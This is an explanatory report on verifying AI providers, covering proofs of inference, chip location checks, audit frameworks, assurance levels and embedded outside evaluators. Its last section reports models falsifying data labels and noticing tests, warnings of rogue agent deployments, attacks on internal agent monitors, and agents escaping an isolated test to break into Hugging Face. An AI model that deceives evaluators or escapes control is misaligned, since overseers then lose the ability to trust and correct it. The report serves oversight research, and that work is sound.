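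A simple trick shows why checking can be cheaper than computing. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Ordinary multiplication takes n³ steps. The checker instead picks a random column of n numbers, r, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

Each of the three products is a matrix times a single column, so the check takes about 3n² steps. For n = 1,000, this is three million steps instead of a billion. If C is wrong and the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime p, the two sides agree with probability at most 1/p. Current systems use a related but more elaborate method, the sumcheck protocol, which also works on committed numbers that the checker never sees.

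These proofs need exact whole numbers, but models normally run on rounded decimals, and the rounding can change with the order of the additions. The provider therefore has to serve a whole-number version of its model. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For FlashProve, the whole-number version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The loss of quality can be small. On a general-knowledge test, Solberg's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals. But safety tests of the original would not automatically apply to the version that customers use, so an auditor would have to test the whole-number version separately.

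Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November, and Sable followed the same month. Solberg compares both with zkLLM, an academic system from 2024:

| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time on one GPU | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.2 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds | Yes |
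| Sable | 32.5 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |

Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, although part of the gain comes from a newer GPU. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) called such proofs impractical and repeated an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, whereas Sable proves the whole reply at once.

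Proving still adds a large overhead. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the reply with Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as producing it with a standard fast system. At public GPU prices, proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. If the refund agent handled a million complaints of that length a day, proving them all would cost $64,000, so the bank would probably ask for proofs only of large or disputed refunds.

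Neither system yet gives the bank everything it would want. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard, but it doesn't detect whether the provider cut the reply short. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends it for auditors of open models, who can also handle a 135-megabyte proof.

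The FlashProve protocol has a security proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so there is good reason to trust its mathematics. The software that runs the protocol has only had ordinary testing, so a programming error could still let a false proof through.

### Proving only a sample of the work

Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid both the whole-number version and most of the cost. In FlashProve-Next, the provider runs its normal model, commits to a record of the computation and proves only randomly chosen blocks of it, with an allowance for rounding. If a share σ of the work is false, the chance that k random checks all miss it is

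(1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, a dishonest provider has a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance of success per attempt. Song chose such a small probability because the provider can discard a failing proof and try again with new random choices. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be about 2⁻⁴¹.

However, the guarantee covers only cheating at or above the threshold σ. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth raises the number of checks in each of three groups from 105 to 691, which takes about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that realistic cheating is cruder, since a provider who swaps in a cheaper model falsifies all of the computation. But Song also describes an exotic trick that could save about 70% of the work of processing a long prompt and mostly escape the checks. The system is also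 at an early stage. Proving a reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, even at a weaker security setting.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even lighter method, in which the provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals the values along a path through the network for the customer to check. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of the same model. Each check reveals some of the model's weights, so the method is poorly suited to closed models if customers can request many checks.

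### Re-running replies

An auditor who has the weights can check replies without cryptographic proofs. The provider logs its replies, and the auditor picks some at random, reruns their prompts on the committed model and compares the results. By the 3/n rule, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching a provider that used a different model for 1% of replies. Rerunning one reply in a thousand adds roughly 0.1% to the computing bill.

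Running the same model on the same prompt doesn't always produce exactly the same values, because different chips add numbers in different orders, so an auditor needs a way to tell rounding differences from cheating. *TOPLOC* does this with compact fingerprints of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its experiments, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Checking a reply is much faster than generating it, because the auditor already has the full text and can process all its tokens together.

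Song notes that a customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the hidden instructions, and so can't use such methods. That is a good reason for the bank not to rely on them alone, but it matters less for an outside auditor, who could re-run replies on the supplier's premises or inside an enclave. For most audits, I expect re-running replies to be the best value among these tools, since the auditor needs confidential access anyway.

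People who receive AI-made content second-hand can't re-run the computation that produced it. Suppose a customer sends the refund agent a photo of a broken phone. A camera or an image generator can attach a signed record of how it made the file. The main standard for these records is C2PA, developed by Adobe, Microsoft and other companies. A generator can also hide a watermark in the image itself, as Google's SynthID does. A valid record or watermark is useful evidence of where the photo came from. Its absence proves nothing, because screenshots usually remove the signed record, heavy editing can damage a watermark, and a fraudster can choose a generator that adds neither.

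### Proofs about training

Checking a model's replies doesn't show how the developer trained it. A regulator might want to know how much computing power a training run used, or whether the developer left out data on dangerous viruses. A proof of training would start from cryptographic commitments to the data, the training program and the initial weights, and show that running the program produces the final weights.

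*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports zero-knowledge methods for this on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took a little over two minutes per billion parameters, and proving took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest. But these times are for a challenge of 512 tokens, and frontier developers train on trillions. Proving every step with an overhead close to FlashProve's would raise the cost of a $1 billion training run to more than $70 billion.

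Re-running parts of the training scales better. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and makes a cryptographic commitment to each copy and to the data used in between. An auditor picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. Repeating 1% of the intervals would take about 1% of the original run's computation. The auditor would need the data, the weights and many similar chips, and would have to allow for rounding errors that grow as training continues. The auditor would also have to trust the developer's account of which runs took place, because a secret run leaves no commitments to check.

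### Checking where a chip is

One way to find secret runs is to keep track of the chips. American export rules restrict which countries may receive advanced AI chips, but smugglers can move a chip after its sale. A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in key and sends it back, and the server measures the time for the round trip, t. If signals travel at speed v, the distance d to the chip is at most

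d = v × t / 2

Suppose an American company has sold chips to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from one of them 10 milliseconds after sending a request. Light travels about 300,000 km a second, or 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, and the signal had to go there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200,000 km a second, which would reduce the limit to 1,000 km, but a careful inspector would still use 1,500 km because part of the route might be a radio link. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, could not have sent this reply because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds.

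A slow reply is much harder to interpret because it could come from a smuggled chip or from one that is where it should be but on a congested network. It therefore justifies little more than a closer look. The time the chip takes to sign its reply is also counted as travel time, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the radius within which the chip could be. This makes the check difficult near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about one millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China.

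The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted it could use it to answer the server from a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Without the key, forwarding the server's messages to Shenzhen would not help, because the round trip would still take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline, so the rules would have to specify what happens when a chip stops responding.

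### Chip-security bills and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law takes effect to impose the requirement. It also allows several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits", and Commerce would decide which to accept. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that owners who can predict an inspection can move chips before the inspectors arrive. Signal checks avoid this problem because a server can run them at any time. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft also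 allows statements from the company itself, which would be the weakest evidence.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about Foster's account. The physics is simple enough that tracking is probably feasible, but the association is right that nobody has shown such a system working across millions of chips and with hostile owners.

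Nvidia has chip-monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), but it has not publicly confirmed that it has the technology to implement the bill. Location software that owners can decline to install would help honest companies prove where their chips are, but it would do little to catch smugglers.

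In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, prompting a protest from Beijing, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills being considered for the package. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding the chip measures, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. As of 4 December, however, congressional leaders had not released the final text, which will determine how strict the location checks are.

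### Verifying agreements between states

If governments agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, each would want evidence that the others were complying. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify "AI pacing requirements", meaning limits on how fast developers advance. Such proofs would show which model a data centre was running, but verifying a limit on training would also require other checks.

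Suppose two states agree not to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that during training. A run at the limit would therefore need about 32,000 chips working for 90 days. Newer chips would reduce that number, but a violation would still need a large building and a lot of electricity.

Inspectors could start with a declared list of data centres and count the chips in each. Signal checks could reveal whether anyone had removed chips between visits. Each data centre would commit to logs of its work, and inspectors would re-run random samples to check whether the logs were accurate. Sensors on power lines or network cables could show whether the chips were doing more work than the logs recorded.

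Attestation is harder to use between rivals. A Chinese inspector has little reason to trust a key that an American company built into a chip, and an American inspector would worry about chips that had spent years in a Chinese building. Re-running samples on a few computers that both sides had examined would require less trust, as would the sensors if each side could inspect them or supply its own. Both approaches are more promising for a treaty than for use by a bank because they wouldn't need every chip to be secure.

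### Who pays, and what is missing

Philanthropy, developers and start-ups support this research. *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's account of the meeting, lists three backers: FAR.AI itself, a non-profit research group; the Center for AI Safety; and the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy. Participants discussed secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs, re-running computations, sensors and formal verification. Anthropic developed FlashProve with academic partners, including researchers at the Swiss university EPFL. Solberg works at a company, MoonMath.ai.

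A developer that funds the tools others will use to check it may have a conflict of interest, but this matters less for proof systems than for audits, because outsiders can examine the code and the mathematics. The greater risk is that developers will fund tools for answering their customers' questions and neglect those that would expose their own secret training runs. Brundage and colleagues ask governments and philanthropists, as well as developers, to fund research and pilots, because the two highest AI Assurance Levels depend on tools that are not ready.

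The most useful next step would be a trial on a frontier developer's real systems. FlashProve's largest test used an open model, and the enclave prototype ran a model small enough for a laptop. Engineers also need secure hardware that spans thousands of chips, and tamper-resistant keys that stay secure for years on hardware a hostile owner controls.

Undeclared data centres are a harder problem, because proofs about declared computers can't rule out undeclared ones. To find them, governments would still depend on customs records, satellite images, electricity data and people willing to report what they have seen.

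## What do the main audit frameworks examine?

An audit framework sets out what an assessor inspects and what counts as good enough, so that two assessors who visit the same company should reach similar conclusions. Frameworks deal with questions that remain even when the supplier of the refund agent gives the bank cryptographic proof of which model answers its customers, such as whether anyone tested that model before switching to it and who would notice if it began paying fraudsters.

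| Framework | What the assessor inspects | Criteria | How often | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's procedures for managing AI | The standard's requirements and the company's own risk limits | Full audit every three years, smaller ones at least yearly | The management system meets the standard |
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls over its information systems | The accountants' Trust Services Criteria | Usually yearly | In an accountant's opinion, the controls worked during a stated period |
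| AIUC-1 | Particular AI agents and the controls around them | AIUC's requirements in six risk areas | Yearly certificate, with tests at least every three months | The agent and its controls met the requirements when last tested |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Whatever the company chooses to review | A voluntary list of good outcomes | No schedule | There is no pass |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* (a proposal) | A frontier developer as a whole | The developer's claims and policies, regulations and best practice | From a few weeks to continuously | The auditor's conclusions hold with a stated degree of confidence |

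### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which a company runs its AI work. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, assess risks, monitor its systems, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, event logs and suppliers. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing.

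These criteria leave many decisions to the company. The refund agent's supplier, for example, must assess the risk of wrongful payments but decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Two suppliers could hold the same certificate even if one tolerated ten times as many wrongful payments as the other.

The certifier first reads the company's documents, then visits and uses interviews and records to check whether staff follow them. It returns at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit and repeats the full audit within three years. It can check only a sample of the records each time.

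ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the certifiers. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that it adds specific criteria for auditors' competence because this certification market is new. The standard also covers conflicts of interest, extra audits between scheduled visits, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. Two annexes on how long an audit should take fill 14 of the 31 pages in ISO's document. This emphasis makes sense because certifiers can most easily undercut competitors by shortening audits.

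According to the accounting firm Sensiba, the American accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. The bank should therefore check when the certifier last assessed its supplier and whether the certifier's accreditation now covers ISO/IEC 42006. The supplier's certificate is also separate from the EU's conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, which concerns the product itself.

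### AIUC-1 and its pairing with SOC 2

AIUC-1 is a framework for certifying individual agents. AIUC, which also has an insurance business, created it with Stanford, the Cloud Security Alliance, the law firm Orrick and the research organisation MITRE. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents, lists six risk areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. A customer-service agent such as the refund agent could leak data, invent facts, use tools unsafely, or fail to pass difficult cases to a person.

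The company first decides which agents to put forward. Schellman, which audits against AIUC-1, says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, such as those that act with the least supervision or access the most sensitive data. AIUC's own team then helps the company find gaps in its policies and safeguards. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, technical testers attack the agent, and an auditor such as BSI examines the company's policies and operational controls. Schellman says the process usually takes four to eight weeks, and Fin says four to ten.

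The tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents, according to Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors and holds the certificate. A certificate lasts 12 months, but the company must have the agent retested at least every three months to keep it. AIUC updates the requirements every quarter, which helps the standard keep up with new attacks but means that agents certified in January and October may have met different requirements.

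AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, helps applicants prepare and accredits the auditors. Under ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations do these jobs. AIUC can therefore change its rules much faster, but no outside accreditor checks its choice of auditors. Most public descriptions of AIUC-1 come from firms that hold the certificate or sell audits. The bank should ask for the test report as well as the certificate, and check what failed and how the supplier dealt with it.

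The scope also needs checking because, as Desai warns, customers may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of a whole system. Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reports that BlackLine called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate. A bank that uses several of BlackLine's agents would need to know which ones the testers examined.

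In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant compares the controls of the company that provides the agent with the Trust Services Criteria. These always include security and can also include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the cases in which a control failed. The bank can learn more from this list than from a certificate.

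A customer can get both kinds of evidence together through a joint offering from AIUC and the accountants' body AICPA. For the refund agent, the accountant would check who can change the payment software, and the AIUC-1 testers would try to talk the agent into paying. Bramwell reports that the partners call this the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. "Comprehensive" overstates its scope, because neither part audits the frontier developer whose model the agent runs on. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, AIUC agrees that dependence on third parties is a risk of using AI in finance.

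The AICPA is also consulting on a proposed update to its SOC 2 criteria. The consultation opened in October (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*) and runs until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). KPMG expects the new version to cover emerging technologies such as AI. For now, examiners have to apply general criteria on software changes and monitoring to products whose behaviour can change without anyone editing the supplier's code.

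### The NIST framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups good practice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function lists outcomes that a company should aim for. Several suit the refund agent well. For example, the company should monitor both how a system behaves in production and any pre-trained model it builds on, and have a way to switch off a system that performs badly.

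The framework sets no pass mark, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. If the supplier says that its agent is "aligned with NIST", that is the supplier's own claim. The bank could hire an auditor to check it, but the two would first have to agree on how much monitoring is enough.

Voluntary guidance can still affect what auditors check. Fieldguide lists the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 among the sources that AIUC-1 turns into testable requirements. A small supplier can also use the NIST framework for free to find what it has neglected before paying for an audit.

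### Auditing a whole frontier developer

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, concerns frontier developers. It counts a general-purpose system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would check the developer's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and best practice in the industry. They would cover four categories of risk:

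- Intentional misuse, in which people use a model for purposes such as cyberattacks, fraud or weapons development.
- Unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files.
- Failures of information security, including theft of model weights or customer data, and sabotage of the models.
- Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or conversations that encourage self-harm.

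Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that did little harm. However, past incidents are poor evidence about harms that have not happened yet. The proposal also deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

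Auditing the whole company is meant to prevent what the paper calls an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about one part but wrong about the overall risk. The paper describes four ways this can happen. An auditor may examine the flagship product while the developer's staff use a riskier internal model. The developer may change a filter, a tool or the hidden instructions after the audit, which the paper calls configuration drift. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may split the same job into harmless-looking steps when it runs as an agent. Finally, the public service may be well protected while the model's weights sit on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could steal them and run the model without safeguards.

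Auditors would therefore examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. They would check hardware because a large amount of unexplained computing could mean that the company is secretly training a model or doesn't know what its own staff are doing. Governance evidence helps auditors judge the other evidence. For example, a safety report deserves less trust if its writer's bonus depended on an early launch.

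Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions helped write the paper, and all of these organizations could gain work if developers adopted its framework. Its reasoning about abstraction errors is sound despite this conflict of interest, but its estimates of cost and readiness warrant more caution.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the developer's systems are. An auditor could therefore conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues expect most published conclusions to be more favourable, because the developer can fix problems before publication.

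| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some safety filters on or off; written statements and some internal information | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some access to model internals; samples of training data and logs; computing records; safety documents; interviews across teams | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
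| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Nobody has an unknown way around the checks or the cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

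At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, does some red teaming and interviews a few key staff. These checks can reveal a model that writes working attack code, or an obvious gap between a policy and the documents that should support it. They can't detect anything the company deliberately hides, and they provide little information about products outside the audit.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, looks for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. Release checklists and records of decisions show whether staff followed the rules. With these methods, the auditor should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results but could still miss a secret training run.

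AAL-3 covers all of the company's activities. Auditors would watch major training runs and releases as they happened, and could examine any system or decision. At AAL-4, auditors would assume the company might be trying to cheat. Several teams would work independently, whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computers, and inspectors would take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think this level might eventually be needed to verify safety agreements between the United States and China.

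### Why the proposal starts with AAL-1 and AAL-2

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. Such limited work would not be considered an audit in some professions, but it is better evidence than a developer's self-assessment.

The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The most capable models probably carry the greatest risks, so a mistaken audit could do more harm, and a more expensive audit is easier to justify. The paper doesn't set an exact boundary for the leading group, but one possible definition is any company that in the past year has produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

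In January 2026 it estimated that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. But AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving its auditor. That is a strong assumption about a developer with billions of dollars at stake in a release, so AAL-2 is better understood as a check on carelessness than as protection against fraud.

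The paper judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for technical and organisational reasons. AAL-3 needs a reliable account of how a developer used its computing power, backed by tools such as cryptographic proofs of training. AAL-4 adds hardware attestation that a determined cheat could not defeat. Auditors would need accreditation, years of access and, from AAL-3 upwards, payment from someone other than the developer. AAL-4 would probably also involve governments and security clearances.

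The paper tentatively estimated that, with significant investment, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Both dates now look optimistic because cryptographic proofs of training still work only on small models.

### One-off and continuous audits

A traditional audit describes a company at one point in time or over a past period. This works reasonably well for things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, but badly for an AI product whose supplier may change the model, instructions or tools in a single afternoon.

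Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the settings and behaviour of a public-facing service, and alert the auditor when they moved outside agreed limits. Auditors would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, including the model version and safety settings. The conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level if those conditions changed materially.

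Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but AI auditors have not agreed on any. The certificate would rarely be valid if every edit to the agent's instructions suspended it, but if only a new model counted, the supplier could raise the payment limit from $200 to $2,000 without a review. A contract could solve much of this for the bank by requiring new tests after a new model version, a new tool, a higher payment limit, or a weaker fraud filter.

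Continuous monitoring also misses problems that the software doesn't measure. A monitor that counts refunds above $200 will not detect a rise in fraudulent refunds of $100. Periodic human reviews are still necessary, partly to check that the monitors measure the right things.

### The refund agent after a model update

Suppose the supplier moves the refund agent to a new version of its model. The new version more readily grants refunds to customers who say a parcel never arrived, and fraudsters soon notice. The bank pays 10,000 refunds a day, averaging $100 each, and 1% of them now go to fraudsters, so it loses $10,000 a day. No human approves these payments because each is below the $200 limit.

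ISO/IEC 42001 could help before the update, because a supplier that follows its own procedures would test the new version on old complaints and might never release it. If the supplier skipped the test, the certifier might not find out until the next surveillance audit, up to a year later, and could miss it even then if the audit sample did not include this update.

The SOC 2 accountant would check whether the right person had approved the change and whether staff had tested it. If both had happened, the accountant could correctly report that the controls worked while the fraud continued. An examination that included processing integrity would be more relevant to the fraud, because that category covers whether a system processes transactions accurately. But the bank would still receive the report only after the period it covered had ended.

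AIUC-1 has the best chance of catching the fault directly. If 200 of its scenarios involve false stories about missing parcels, and the new model has a 2% chance of accepting each story, the testers would expect four failures. The chance of seeing none is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. They could still miss a weakness that only appears with this bank's customers or forms. Because the tests are quarterly, an update the day after one could cost the bank about $900,000 before the next, and an update on a random day would cost $450,000 on average.

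The NIST framework would not detect the problem by itself, but a supplier that had adopted its monitoring advice would probably notice the rise in refunds. An audit of the frontier developer might show that the new model is easier to deceive in general. At AAL-2, it could also show whether the developer had followed its own release rules. But an audit of the developer, at any level, would not normally cover the supplier's refund rules or the bank's payment records.

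The bank could find the problem sooner by having staff investigate 100 random refunds every day. If they recognise every fraudulent claim they check, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding one within three days, after the bank has lost about $30,000. If they recognise only half, this would take six days. Certificates can help the bank choose a supplier, but they can't replace these routine checks.

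### Do management-system certificates reward paperwork?

Critics of certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 argue that they reward companies for writing good documents. A supplier can buy templates, hold the required meetings and keep tidy records without making its agent any harder to fool. Fieldguide, which holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, says that governance certifications show that a vendor runs a responsible company, but not how its AI will behave in unusual situations. Fieldguide has a reason to stress this difference, because it promotes its AIUC-1 certificate as the remedy.

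Certifiers reject the charge. In Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*, a Schellman representative describes the firm's decision to become an accredited certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 and says, "We're not check-the-box auditors." A certifier's description of its own work is weak evidence. ISO/IEC 42006's rules on competence and audit time are a better answer, because an accreditation body can check whether certifiers follow them. Accountants have similar worries about the quality of SOC 2 work. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance to help reviewers identify risks in these engagements.

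The best argument for auditing management is that tests cover only the current version of a product. A test in January can't show how an agent will behave after an update in March, but a company with a working release procedure is more likely to catch a bad update before it reaches customers. Auditors use the company's records to find out whether the procedure works. For example, a release checklist that records a failed test and a postponed launch is good evidence that the company takes the checklist seriously.

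The critics are right that the certificate shows very little about the agent itself, but management audits are still useful. Fini, another seller of customer-service agents, says that most regulated buyers end up asking for both kinds of assurance, and the bank should do the same. It should also ask the supplier for its file on the last model update, including the test results, the name of the person who approved the release, and any problems customers reported afterwards. A supplier that manages its updates well will already have these records.

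## What access do outside evaluators get, and do their findings change anything?

The bank can ask its supplier for records of a model update, but it has no such leverage over the frontier developer that made the model. It relies on outside evaluators for evidence about the developer, and they have usually seen far less than the developer's own staff. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some of these evaluators work inside their companies.

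### From short tests to longer visits

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. These tests can be short. In 2026, Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting models that deceive their developers, had three days with a nearly finished version of GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also wrote in 41% to 51% of samples that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

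In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning, and see private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents could not yet make such a deployment very hard to stop.

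Evaluators also began to test the companies' defences. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week exercises. In the first, a METR employee attacked some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In the second, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises exposed new vulnerabilities. A customer with an ordinary account could not have found them, because the monitors cover only the companies' internal agents.

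### What the Hugging Face incident showed

METR published its warning about rogue deployments in May. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated cyber-security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR later published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified in writing to the US Senate about the incident and similar risks across the industry.

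A test of the finished model would have come too late, because the agents broke out much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that outsiders need the same access as employees. It gives three reasons why testing only the final version is not enough: some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, many depend on the company's procedures and controls as much as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

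The first two reasons fit the Hugging Face case well. The agents were running inside OpenAI, and the isolation that failed was part of the company's set-up. An evaluator who received a copy of the model and ran it on another computer would have tested that computer's isolation instead. They would probably also have run only one or a few agents at a time, and so missed what a large group of agents did together.

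It is less clear that an evaluator inside OpenAI would have prevented the break-in. The evaluator would have needed to watch the right benchmark run at the right moment, or to notice beforehand that the isolation was weak. METR's general warning two months earlier did not prevent it. Still, the monitoring exercises found weaknesses in three weeks, so an evaluator with permission to attack the test environment would have had a reasonable chance of preventing the break-in.

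### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Because competitors would have trouble checking a promise to slow down from outside, he proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did. Under the commitment, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess both finished models and how the company trains them.

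According to Krywko, Amodei wrote that the evaluators would have the right to publish and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Like those supervisors, the evaluators have a desk on site and daily contact with the company, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

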